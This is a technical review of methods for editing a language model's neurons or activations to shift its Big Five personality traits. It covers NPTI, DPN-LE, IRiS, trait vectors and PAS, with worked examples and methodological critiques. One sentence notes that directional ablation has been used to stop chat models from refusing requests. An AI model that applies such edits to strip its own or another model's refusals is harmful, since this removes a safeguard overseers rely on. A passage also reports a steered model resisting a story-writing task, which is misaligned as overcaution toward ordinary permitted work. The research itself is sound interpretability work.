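For the extraversion neuron with δ = 0.20, the exponent is −10 × 0.05 = −0.5, so f is 1/(1 + 0.607), or 0.62. If the neuron's a₉₅ is 2, the edit adds 1.4 × 2 × 0.62 = 1.74, which would raise an original value of 0.3 to 2.04 at a given token. For a push toward introversion, the clamp would instead reduce the 0.3 to zero.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of δ, with γ and a₉₅ unchanged. A neuron at the threshold still gets an addition of 1.06, about 60% of what the neuron with twice the difference gets.

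| δ | f(δ) | Addition when γ = 1.4 and a₉₅ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 2.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 2.72 |

The edit keeps the neuron active on every token, whereas the extraverted description made it active on 55% of them. The neuron's original value can't be lower than −0.28, so adding 1.74 raises it to at least 1.46. NPTI therefore exaggerates the difference between the two poles instead of recreating the state that the description produced.

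The formula doesn't cap a neuron's edited value, so Deng and colleagues' explanation that a₉₅ keeps the change within each neuron's upper bounds is only loosely true. If the example neuron is already at 2, the edit raises it to 3.74. For any neuron with |δ| above about 0.24, the edit adds more than a₉₅.

The clamp is gentler than the addition because it changes a low-pole neuron only on tokens where the neuron is active, and it leaves small negative values as they are. However, it erases any information the neuron's positive values carried, since 0.3 and 3 both become zero. The addition shifts all of a neuron's values by the same amount, which preserves the differences between tokens.

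### Adding and clamping compared

Deng and colleagues don't report how much of the effect comes from raising one set of neurons and how much from clamping the other. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tested two similar operations separately, though on recognizing traits rather than expressing them. They showed LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and looked for neurons that respond more to statements about one trait than to those about the other four. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the residual stream which trait a statement is about.

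They then tried to make the probe give a wrong answer by editing neurons in layer 16. When they raised the neurons for a chosen wrong trait to nearly their highest normal values, the probe often switched to that trait and rarely to any other. When they lowered the neurons for the correct trait, the probe also changed its answer, but mostly to traits other than the intended one. Doing both worked best, switching the probe to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits.

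If NPTI works in a similar way, the additions cause most of the change in personality, and the clamp mainly keeps the opposing neurons from counteracting it. Clamping the introversion neurons without the additions might leave a model neither introverted nor especially extraverted. This is a guess based on a different task, but it would be easy to check by running NPTI with only one of the two rules.

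### How many neurons the edit changes

Zheng and colleagues counted the neurons that NPTI selects in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The percentages below are shares of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons.

| Trait | High pole | Low pole | Both poles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 28,193 (6.1%) | 31,790 (6.9%) | 59,983 (13.1%) |
| Conscientiousness | 10,278 (2.2%) | 16,997 (3.7%) | 27,275 (5.9%) |
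| Extraversion | 27,427 (6.0%) | 24,519 (5.3%) | 51,946 (11.3%) |
| Agreeableness | 21,008 (4.6%) | 21,083 (4.6%) | 42,091 (9.2%) |
| Neuroticism | 19,211 (4.2%) | 16,313 (3.6%) | 35,524 (7.7%) |

The last column shows how large the intervention is. Zheng and colleagues describe NPTI as modifying about 20,000 neurons per trait, but an edit in either direction raises the neurons of one pole and clamps those of the other. Their two columns must count the poles separately, because the columns would be identical if each included every neuron that an edit changes. An average edit therefore involves about 43,000 neurons, or 9.5% of the total, although the clamped ones change only on tokens where they would have been active.

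The number of neurons varies by trait, with more than twice as many for openness as for conscientiousness. The method counts differences in activity between two sets of answers, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that a trait takes up more of the model. If imaginative and conventional characters differ more in vocabulary than careful and careless ones do, that alone would give openness more neurons.

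### The weighting function and the threshold

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, varying the method's settings one at a time. First they removed the weighting function f, so that every selected neuron had the full γ · a₉₅ added to it. The trait scores hardly changed, but the text became much less fluent for most traits. They conclude that neurons with a small δ have less to do with personality and more to do with other things, such as fluency, so it makes sense to add less to them.

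This may be right, but removing f also makes the whole edit stronger. In the example with a₉₅ = 2, the addition rises from 1.06 to 2.8 for a neuron at the threshold and from 1.74 to 2.8 for the neuron with δ = 0.20. Deng and colleagues found that raising γ reduces fluency too, so the lost fluency could come from the extra strength rather than from how the method distributes it among neurons. A fairer test would have removed f and lowered γ until the average addition was the same as before.

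They also varied the 10% threshold. Lowering it to include more neurons gradually raised the trait score but reduced fluency. They settled on 10% because fluency had leveled off there while the trait score was still fairly high. The pattern was similar for all five traits. So neurons that differ by less than 10% between the poles also contribute something to the trait, and the threshold is a compromise between trait expression and fluency rather than a boundary between personality neurons and ordinary ones.

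The 10% threshold seems to carry over to other models reasonably well. Deng and colleagues kept the same threshold and weighting function for Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 and adjusted only γ. Wei and colleagues also used the threshold in their own method, with a different γ for each model family. A developer still has to repeat the search for each new model, because neuron 12,975 in layer 15 of LLaMA has no counterpart at that position in Qwen.

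### Where the neurons are and where editing works

NPTI edits neurons in all 32 layers. To see which layers matter, Deng and colleagues edited the selected neurons in one layer at a time, and then in blocks of five neighboring layers. They tested only agreeableness and neuroticism. Editing the middle layers changed the trait score the most, and they report that the bottom layers mattered as well. No block of five was as effective as editing every layer, and finding the best layers takes time, so they kept all 32.

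This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the selected neurons are in the deeper layers, near the output. They take this as a sign that the model's more complex knowledge, including what it knows about personality, emerges in later layers. But editing a single deep layer has less effect than editing a middle one, even though it changes more neurons, so the number of selected neurons in a layer doesn't seem to indicate how much that layer contributes to personality.

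There are two likely reasons. First, a change in layer 15 passes through 17 more layers, which can build on it and use attention to carry it forward to later tokens, while a change in the last layer can only make some next words a little more probable than others. Second, many deep neurons probably reflect the choice of words. Suppose a neuron near the output is active whenever the model is about to write "exciting". Extraverted answers contain that word more often, so the neuron gets a high δ, but its activity is a result of the model acting extraverted and does little to cause it. The method can't distinguish causes from results because it selects neurons only by how their activity correlates with the prompt.

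Even the number of personality neurons in each layer is uncertain, because Wei and colleagues' result differs from Deng and colleagues'. Wei and colleagues applied the 10% rule separately to questions on 30 topics and found that personality neurons were most common in the middle layers for every topic. They studied both LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but they present detailed layer counts only for conscientiousness, in eight selected layers. The choice of model, the trait or the division into topics could each explain the difference.

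Harada and Hamada found yet another distribution in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, though agreeableness neurons were already common in the earliest layers. These neurons recognize which trait a statement describes, so they may not be the ones a model uses when it writes in character.

Their editing experiments give another reason not to infer control from correlation. Besides editing neurons to change the probe's answer, they tried to change the model's own answer when asked which trait a statement is about. Editing layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended trait, even though edits in that layer had easily changed the probe's answer. To get an effect, they had to edit the most selective 30% of neurons across the whole model, or roughly 138,000. This produced the intended answer about half the time for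 extraversion, the trait that worked best. When they aimed for agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "extraversion" instead.

NPTI evidently does better than this at changing what a model writes, with an average score of 9.43 on PersonalityBench, where 6 means no effect. One reason may be that NPTI's edit applies to hundreds of tokens in a free-text answer, whereas Harada and Hamada edited only the first token of the answer and judged the result by that token.

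### The missing comparison with random neurons

Deng and colleagues compare NPTI with prompting, fine-tuning and two other methods of editing a model's internal values, but they don't report the effect of editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Editing 43,000 neurons is a large disturbance, and without that comparison it's unclear how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

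A disturbance that just made the model sound odd wouldn't raise the PersonalityBench score, which depends on a difference between the high-pole and low-pole runs. It is less clear that the selected neurons are special. Information inside a language model is often spread so widely that almost any large sample of neurons contains some of it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used neuron activity to detect when a model was making up medical information. Randomly chosen sets of neurons, as large as the selected sets, still did this fairly well in four models, scoring between 0.76 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment tested detection, not editing, but it shows that a correlation between a neuron's activity and some property can be weak evidence that the neuron is special.

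Studies of other abilities have compared the selected neurons with random ones and found that the selected neurons had a much larger effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons for grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, or 1.1% of the neurons in a model with as many neurons as LLaMA-3-8B. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the model's predicted next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% when the researchers disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

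The gap was even wider in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which studies how a model's answer changes when a statement contains a word like "not". Restoring 256 selected neurons shifted the balance between the original answer and the alternative by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 22.0% and −0.3%.

The closest test of this kind for personality is on attention heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used system prompts to give Qwen2.5-7B a persona, then set the outputs of certain heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply when it zeroed the heads that contributed most to the persona in three layers, but not when it zeroed random heads. This is good evidence that those heads help to carry out a persona prompt. It doesn't show that editing feed-forward neurons works for the same reason, or that the heads could produce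 a persona without the prompt.

Later studies of personality neurons don't appear to have compared their edits with edits to random neurons. Harada and Hamada found that the neuron sets for different traits overlap less than random sets would, but they didn't edit random neurons. In their main experiments, Zheng et al. and Wei et al. compared their methods with NPTI and with prompts.

The most informative control for NPTI would edit 43,000 neurons with |δ| below 10%, raising or clamping each one according to the sign of its δ and adjusting γ so that the edit is as strong overall as the original. If the model still sounded extraverted, personality would depend on many weak tendencies throughout the network, and the 10% rule would only be a convenient way to choose some of them. The threshold experiment suggests that such an edit would have at least some effect, because adding weaker neurons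 kept raising the trait score.

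## Choosing neurons more narrowly, by effect size and by situation

NPTI changes about 43,000 neurons to shift one trait, and some of them probably respond to slang or word choice more than to temperament. Two methods from 2026 select neurons more narrowly. Zheng and colleagues' DPN-LE (Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing) edits only the few neurons whose values change most between the two poles of a trait. Wei and colleagues' IRiS (Identify-Retrieve-Steer) has a separate set of neurons for each of 30 everyday topics and weights the sets according to the question.

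### How DPN-LE selects neurons

For each trait, Zheng and colleagues put the first 1,000 of PersonalityBench's roughly 36,000 questions into prompts with high-pole and low-pole descriptions, drawn at random from the 80 for each pole. The prompt tells the model to immerse itself in the persona and ends where the answer should begin. At that last token, the researchers record every neuron's value after the gate. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this search should take much less compute than NPTI's, which covers every token of tens of thousands of answers.

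They then compute two numbers for each neuron:

s = (average value under high-pole prompts) − (average value under low-pole prompts)

d = s / σ

Here σ is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the neuron's value varies among prompts for the same pole. The ratio d is Cohen's d, which psychologists use to express the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them.

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 under high-pole prompts and 0.5 under low-pole ones, so s = 0.4. If its standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, then σ = √((0.09 + 0.25)/2) ≈ 0.41 and d ≈ 0.97.

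DPN-LE keeps a neuron if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is in the top 0.5% of its layer. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. If the values follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means a random high-pole prompt gives the neuron a higher value than a random low-pole prompt about 71% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues apply the method only to layers 12 to 31 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where the activations for high-pole and low-pole prompts form separate clusters. They saw these clusters by plotting the activations with principal component analysis, which compresses thousands of values into two dimensions. The method selects about 72 neurons in each of these 20 layers, for a total of 1,407 to 1,433 neurons per trait, about 97% fewer than NPTI edits.

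### The edit and its weighted variant

To push toward the high pole, DPN-LE replaces the value h of each selected neuron with

h′ = h + γs

To push toward the low pole, DPN-LE subtracts γs. Neurons that are more active under low-pole prompts have a negative s, so the high-pole edit, which adds γs, lowers their activations. NPTI would clamp these activations at zero, but DPN-LE shifts them by a fixed amount.

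With γ at 1, the neuron in the example might go from 0.7 to 1.1, which is above its average under high-pole descriptions. The edit can therefore exaggerate the effect of a description, as NPTI's does. Zheng and colleagues got their best trait scores with γ between 0.8 and 1.5, depending on the trait and pole. With γ tuned this way, DPN-LE averaged 9.11 on PersonalityBench, and NPTI averaged 9.43.

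The weighted variant, DPN-LE_w, multiplies each addition by a weight between 0.75 and 1, and the weight is higher for neurons with a larger |d|. Zheng and colleagues designed it for larger selections, such as the top 3% of each layer, where more of the neurons are likely to be weakly related to the trait.

At the usual 0.5% and γ = 1, weighting lowered the average trait score from 8.59 to 8.33 and raised fluency from 9.33 to 9.63. A weaker edit would be expected to produce most of this change. If the weights are spread evenly, they average about 0.875. Interpolating to that strength between the paper's unweighted results at γ = 0.8 and γ = 1 gives a trait score of 8.23 and fluency of 9.66. The results show little sign that it matters which neurons get the higher weights.

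### How many neurons are enough?

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they selected in each layer while keeping γ at 1. The neuron counts in the table are calculated from the layer size, and the scores are averages over the five traits.

| Share of each layer | Neurons over 20 layers | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 290 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | about 1,430 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
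| 1% | about 2,870 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | about 5,730 | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | about 8,600 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

In the top row, fewer than 300 neurons, or about one in 1,600 in the whole model, moved the trait score nearly 40% of the way from no effect (6) to a perfect score (10), with almost no loss of fluency. Going from 0.5% to 3% added only 0.09 to the trait score and made the text much less fluent.

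Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of highly trait-specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one. But because γ stayed the same, each larger selection was also a stronger edit. The 3% selection might have produced fluent text at a lower γ. Editing many neurons doesn't necessarily ruin the text, since NPTI edits about 30 times as many neurons as DPN-LE and Deng and colleagues reported a fluency of 9.86 for NPTI.

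The effect of selecting more neurons also differs widely between traits, which the averages don't show. For agreeableness, the trait score kept rising, from 8.28 at 0.5% to 9.00 at 3%, and fluency fell only from 9.76 to 9.42. For extraversion, going from 0.5% to 1% cut the trait score from 8.39 to 7.09 and fluency from 9.20 to 7.03. A developer who wants an agreeable model could reasonably select more than 0.5% of neurons, while 0.5% may already be close to the limit for extraversion.

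### Are the selected neurons specific to personality?

Zheng and colleagues' counts show that a great many neurons differ strongly between the poles. One would expect only a few to do so if the selected neurons were specific to personality, as the researchers describe them. The table gives the share of all neurons with |d| above 0.8 in the first layer they edited in each model.

| Trait | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, layer 12 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 14 |
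|---|---|---|
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Extraversion | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| Neuroticism | 29.2% | 36.4% |

The LLaMA column adds up to 144%, so the average neuron in layer 12 passes the effect-size test for about one and a half traits, compared with two in Qwen. Many neurons must therefore distinguish the poles of several traits, so a large d for extraversion is poor evidence that a neuron relates to extraversion in particular.

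The cutoff on |s| is what makes the selection small. In LLaMA's layer 12, 5,799 neurons pass the effect-size test for openness, and the cutoff reduces them to about 72. Applied alone, the cutoff would leave roughly 1,440 neurons over 20 layers, nearly the same as the final count. Zheng and colleagues found that the effect-size test removed only 1–4% of the neurons above the cutoff, even for the noisiest traits. So in practice DPN-LE selects the neurons whose average values change most, and Cohen's d has almost no effect on the selection.

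Since s equals d times σ, a neuron can have a large s simply because its values vary a lot. Suppose neuron A has a d of 2 and a σ of 0.1, so its s is 0.2. Neuron B has a d of 0.9 and a σ of 1, so its s is 0.9. DPN-LE would choose B over A, although A separates the poles much more reliably.

A practical argument for choosing B is that adding γs to it makes a bigger change. Zheng and colleagues choose by magnitude because they want neurons that strongly influence the output. However, a neuron's influence also depends on the length of its output row wᵢ, which neither test takes into account. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked. That study compared whole vectors rather than neurons, so it is only indirect evidence against selecting by magnitude.

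DPN-LE's high-pole and low-pole sets are also "mutually exclusive", but this follows from the selection rule, since no neuron can have a d both above 0.8 and below −0.8. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) makes a similar choice when looking for the weights that support a persona. Ordinary pruning can pick overlapping weights for opposite personas, so the method assigns each weight to whichever persona has the higher score for it. Both methods impose the separation, so it doesn't show that the model uses separate neurons or weights for the two poles.

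A better test of specificity compares a trait with other traits, as Harada and Hamada did. They acknowledge, however, that their selection rule favors the low overlap they found between traits. The test should also include tasks unrelated to personality. DPN-LE's edits lower math accuracy for most traits, usually by less than NPTI's, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of the selected neurons are also involved in reasoning.

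A small edit like DPN-LE's may still be useful, whatever else its neurons do. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cites other recent work in which restricting an intervention to a subset of neurons improved steering. To test whether DPN-LE's choice of neurons matters, researchers could edit 72 other neurons per layer, chosen at random from the thousands that pass the effect-size test, and raise γ until the total change is as large as DPN-LE's.

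### The influence of the prompt's wording

DPN-LE measures neuron activations right after a prompt that contains the personality description. If the high-pole descriptions contain words like "organized" and "disciplined" and the low-pole ones contain "spontaneous" and "flexible", a neuron that responds to those words or their general meaning will have a large d, even if it is unrelated to how the model later behaves.

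The sample also has little variety for its size. The 1,000 prompts share 80 descriptions, so each description appears about a dozen times, and ChatGPT wrote nearly all of them from the same list of facets. Every reading also comes from the same position in the same template, which probably keeps σ small and may help explain why so many neurons pass the 0.8 test.

The last token of the prompt can still be a good place to read activations for controlling a model. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from several positions in the text and tested them on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets included moods, writing styles, refusals and mentions of ordinary things like cats. Vectors from the last prompt token succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed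 the behavior. They argue that the most useful state is the one just before the model carries out the behavior.

That state also contains information about the chat format, the question and how text usually continues. To remove this information, Ye and colleagues subtract a matched state without the target behavior. DPN-LE subtracts low-pole averages from high-pole averages, which does much the same for anything both sets of prompts share, such as the template. This can't remove the wording of the descriptions, because the wording differs between the two sets. Repeating the search with descriptions by different writers, or with text that expresses the trait without naming it, would show how many of the same neurons are selected again.

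Zheng and colleagues lowered the effect-size threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A neuron with an effect size of 0.3 has a higher value on a random high-pole prompt than on a random low-pole one only about 58% of the time. They say they lowered the threshold because Qwen's activations generally differ less between the poles. This is surprising, because more of its neurons pass the 0.8 test in the table above, but the explanation may be right for later layers. For neuroticism, the method selects an average of 88 neurons per layer of a possible 95, so about 7% of the neurons above the magnitude cutoff fail even the looser test.

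### Evidence that a trait's neurons vary with the situation

DPN-LE uses the same neurons whether the question is about a deadline or a family dinner, which may not be ideal. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Big Five trait vectors worked well in some contexts and poorly in others. The paper suggests that averaging over many characters and questionnaire items may produce a personality too generic for the model to use.

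Psychologists had a similar debate about people. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that broad traits predict behavior poorly across situations. He and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people are consistent in how they respond to particular kinds of situation. A person might reliably be talkative with friends and quiet in meetings. Wei and colleagues looked for a similar kind of consistency in language models.

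They applied NPTI's 10% rule to each of their 30 topics, such as travel, money and relationships, which gave 30 sets of neurons per trait. They then plotted the sets based on how often each set's neurons were active. The two most distant topics within a trait were about as far apart as two different traits, while related topics tended to be close together.

This shows that the neurons the 10% rule selects depend on the questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents extraversion differently at work and on vacation. The comparison uses the largest distance among 30 topics, which will be much larger than a typical one. The plotted values are also raw activity rates, so a neuron that is active whenever the text mentions airports would help separate travel from money even if it had nothing to do with personality. Plotting the same neurons while the model answers without a personality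 description would show how much of the distance comes from the topic alone.

Wei and colleagues also compared four topics within one trait, with 1,200 questions each, and found that the neuron activity for each topic formed its own cluster. Here they used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find directions that separate the groups, so we would expect fairly distinct clusters.

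### How IRiS works

IRiS first builds a bank of neurons. For every trait and topic, it stores the high-pole and low-pole sets. For each neuron in them, it also stores the activity rates, the difference δ between those rates, and the neuron's 95th-percentile value a₉₅.

For a new question, the method measures how each neuron's activity rate differs between the two poles. It then compares this pattern with the stored pattern for each topic using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. A softmax function turns the 30 similarities into weights eₜ that add up to 1:

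eₜ = exp(similarityₜ) / Σ exp(similarity)

To push toward the high pole, IRiS changes a neuron's value n to

n′ = n + Σ eₜ · γ · a₉₅ · f(δₜ)

The sum covers the topics in which the neuron belongs to the high-pole set, and f is NPTI's weighting function. A neuron that belongs to the set for every topic gets about the same push as in NPTI. A neuron that belongs only for topics with a combined weight of 0.4 gets about 40% of that push, so an NPTI addition of 1.74 would become about 0.70. IRiS also clamps low-pole neurons at zero, but only for topics whose weight exceeds 0.10.

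The situation has less influence under the published formula than this description suggests. Cosine similarities can't exceed 1, so the softmax gives the topics nearly equal weights. If one topic matched perfectly and the other 29 had a similarity of zero, the perfect match would get a weight of 8.6% and the others 3.2% each. With more realistic similarities of 0.5 for the best topic and 0.3 for the rest, the weights would be 4.0% and 3.3%.

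If the researchers used the formula exactly as printed, IRiS would give the largest push to neurons that qualify in many topics, so it would act more like a filter for neurons that work in every situation than a way of choosing neurons for one. The clamp would also almost never apply, because hardly any topic could reach a weight of 0.10. Wei and colleagues report that fluency was stable between thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20, as expected if neither setting clamped anything. But their code may scale the similarities before the softmax, which could make the weights much less equal.

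To check whether the weights pick suitable topics, Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to label questions by topic. The classifier's topic was among IRiS's top two for 6.1% to 20.6% of PersonalityBench's test questions, depending on the trait, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. For most traits this is only two or three times the chance rate, and for agreeableness it is no better than chance, though Wei and colleagues call the accuracy high.

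### What IRiS gains over NPTI

The table compares the two methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using PersonalityBench and Wei and colleagues' own SPBench.

| Trait | PersonalityBench, NPTI / IRiS | SPBench, NPTI / IRiS |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 / 9.63 | 9.04 / 9.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 / 9.09 | 8.51 / 8.66 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 / 9.90 | 9.58 / 9.63 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 / 9.36 | 8.82 / 9.09 |
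| Neuroticism | 9.92 / 9.94 | 9.53 / 9.59 |
| Average | 9.43 / 9.59 | 9.09 / 9.26 |

On PersonalityBench, IRiS's lead comes entirely from openness. Without that trait, NPTI would be slightly ahead. The SPBench results are more favorable to IRiS, which improved all five traits and nearly matched fine-tuning (9.27). However, SPBench's questions come from the same 30 topics as the neuron bank, so they don't test how IRiS handles unfamiliar situations.

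IRiS also averaged higher than NPTI on other models, slightly on Qwen3-8B (9.89 vs. 9.83) and by more on Gemma-3-12B (9.86 vs. 9.55) and Qwen3-0.6B (9.60 vs. 9.28). Five graduate students in psychology ranked answers from four methods and gave IRiS the best average rank (2.18), followed by the description prompt (2.42) and NPTI (2.62).

IRiS was slower than NPTI, taking 0.15 seconds per test question compared with 0.09, but its edits did not reduce reasoning ability much. The edited models solved between 69.3% and 79.8% of the GSM8K math problems, depending on the trait and pole, compared with 78.8% for the unedited model.

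The sample answers show a difference that the scores may miss. When asked to write a fairy tale, a model set to low openness with the adjective prompt or NPTI complained but still wrote an imaginative story, while one set to low openness with IRiS resisted the task. Wei and colleagues consider this resistance more faithful to a conventional person, but acknowledge that a model that refuses requests is less useful.

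Another sample suggests that choosing neurons by topic doesn't exclude the ones for slang. In answer to a question about a friend walking home alone at night, both NPTI and IRiS made the agreeable model write "walkin'" and "gettin'", while the adjective prompt produced ordinary spelling. Dropping the final g has no obvious connection to being trusting or cooperative.

It's also unclear how much of IRiS's improvement comes from matching the situation. Wei and colleagues varied γ and the clamping threshold but don't report a version that weights all 30 topics equally. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from favoring neurons that qualify in many topics, and developers could skip the retrieval step.

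## Adding trait vectors to the residual stream

NPTI, DPN-LE and IRiS all depend on deciding which neurons belong to a trait. A developer can avoid that decision by working on the residual stream, which collects the output of every neuron and attention head. To make a trait vector for extraversion, for example, the developer records the stream while the model processes extraverted text and then introverted text, and subtracts the introverted average from the extraverted one. Adding the vector to the stream while the model answers new questions should make the answers more extraverted, and subtracting it should make them more introverted.

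### From contrasting texts to a vector

*Persona Non Grata*, a paper on the safety of models with personas, uses a simple version of the procedure. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) has 200 pairs of sentences, one from each pole, with the same length, topic and sentence structure. The model reads all 400 sentences, and the researchers record the stream at the last token of each one, at a chosen layer. They then compute

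v = (average stream over high-pole sentences) − (average stream over low-pole sentences)

and scale v to length 1. While the model writes, the edit replaces the stream x at that layer with x + αv.

In LLaMA-3-8B, v has 4,096 entries. Suppose one entry averages 0.8 over the extraverted sentences and 0.2 over the introverted ones, a difference of 0.6. If v has a length of 3 before scaling, the scaled entry is 0.2, and an edit with α = 2 adds 0.4 to that entry of the stream. Where the two averages are equal, the entry of v is zero and the edit leaves the stream's entry unchanged. Averaging the 200 differences within pairs gives the same v as subtracting the two overall averages. The sentences are paired so that the two sets differ in the trait and little else.

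The meaning of the coefficient α varies between papers because they scale v differently. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the stream by the full distance between the two averages. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, use half that distance as their unit, so α = 1 would move the stream from the midpoint between the averages to one of them. If v is scaled to length 1, α is measured in the units of the model's activations, whose scale differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each entry of the stream varies among texts of the same kind. The average variance was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so the typical standard deviation was 600 to 800 times larger in Gemma. A value of α large enough to transform the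 LLaMA model's behavior would therefore have no noticeable effect on the Gemma model.

### What the variants change

Trait-vector methods differ in which texts they compare, how they compute a direction from the recorded activations, and how they use that direction.

| Method | Contrasting data | Direction | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | one pair of prompts | difference between the two | adds it to the stream at one layer |
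| Contrastive activation addition | many matched pairs | average difference | adds it to the stream |
| Persona vectors | the model's own answers under opposite instructions | average difference over the answers | adds it to the stream |
| Regression or probe direction | texts with trait scores or labels | weights that best predict the score or label | adds the weights to the stream |
| Directional ablation | usually as for an average difference | same as for an average difference | removes the part of the stream that lies along it |
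| PAS | one person's questionnaire statements | probe weights, one set per attention head | shifts the outputs of selected heads |

Turner and colleagues introduced ActAdd (Activation Addition) in 2023. It computes the vector from a single pair of prompts, which takes very little compute, but the vector also captures every other difference between the prompts. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2, averages over many pairs, so accidental differences partly cancel. If these differences are random, averaging over 200 pairs reduces them to about 7% of their size in a single pair. Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences, so if the extraverted sentences consistently contain more exclamation marks, the vector will also make the model more likely to use them.

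Some evidence suggests that the extra pairs are useful. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which reports the 50-behavior experiments mentioned earlier, Bas and Novak (2025) varied the number of examples used to build a vector for a vegan persona. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent. They conclude that about ten examples are enough to find the direction and that a hundred or more reduce the noise. They also found that a vector's separation doesn't predict its success (a correlation of −0.045), but this result is harder to interpret because they describe separation both as a distance between activations and as a difference in trait scores between the example texts.

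The persona-vectors pipeline of Chen and colleagues (2025) automates data collection. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage a trait and instructions that discourage it, and a judge model rates each answer for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the pipeline to altruism and keeps a pair of answers only if the encouraged one scores at least 50 out of 100 and the discouraged one scores below 50. The researchers then average the residual stream over all tokens of each answer and subtract as before. Bas and Novak used five instructions of each kind with 20 questions, for 200 answers per behavior.

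Chen and colleagues studied undesirable traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Feng and colleagues used the same pipeline for their ten Big Five vectors. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the pipeline contrasts answers that show a trait with answers that don't. An "outgoing" vector could therefore differ from the reverse of a "solitary" one. *Persona Non Grata* treats the two as the same and reverses the sign of the high-pole vector to get the low pole.

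Because the texts are the model's own answers, the vector describes a state the model reaches when it plays the part, though this may not be the best state to copy. In the experiments described above, Ye and colleagues found that vectors from the last token of the prompt steered the model more than twice as often as vectors averaged over finished answers.

### Probe directions and ablation

A direction can also come from a probe, like the one Harada and Hamada trained to read traits from the stream. For a numerical score s, researchers usually fit a linear regression:

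s = w · x + b

For a yes-or-no label, researchers use logistic regression, which passes the same weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability. In both kinds of regression, the weights w form a list as long as the stream vector, so researchers can add αw to the stream as if it were a trait vector. Regression is appealing because it can use the whole range of scores, including moderate ones, while a mean difference uses only the two groups.

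Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. If v̂ is the trait vector scaled to length 1, the standard edit is

x′ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

The product x · v̂ measures how far the stream extends along the trait vector, and the edit sets this product to zero. Researchers have used this edit to stop chat models from refusing requests.

Ablation is less suited to changing personality. Suppose the distance along the extraversion direction averages 5 in extraverted replies and 3 in introverted ones. Ablation sets both to 0, which is outside the usual range for either, so there's no particular reason to expect an introverted model. Reversing the sign of the direction doesn't help, because ablating the opposite direction makes exactly the same change.

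### How PAS shifts attention heads

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents Personality Activation Search, a four-step method designed to match a particular person rather than one pole of a trait. It takes that person's answers to the 120-item IPIP-NEO as input.

1. It turns each statement into a question ("Given a statement of you … Do you agree?") and makes a positive sample that ends in "Yes" and a negative one that ends in "No".
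2. It records the output of every attention head on these samples and trains a logistic probe for each head on 60% of them.
3. It tests the probes on the other 40% and selects the K heads with the most accurate ones. The normalized weights of each head's probe become that head's direction.
4. It searches for the strength α, between 0 and 10, at which the model's questionnaire answers are closest to the person's.

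The search in the last step repeatedly narrows the range, which works if the error falls to a single minimum and then rises. When the model generates text, PAS adds ασ to the output of each selected head, where σ is a vector along the head's direction, scaled by α. Zhu and colleagues say they need to store only about 1,000 numbers per person. At 128 numbers per head, that covers roughly eight of LLaMA-3-8B's 1,024 heads.

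Each attention head's output passes through a fixed matrix before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Shifting a head's output by a constant vector therefore adds a constant vector to the stream. This makes PAS equivalent to adding small trait vectors at several layers, except that each vector must be one the selected heads can produce.

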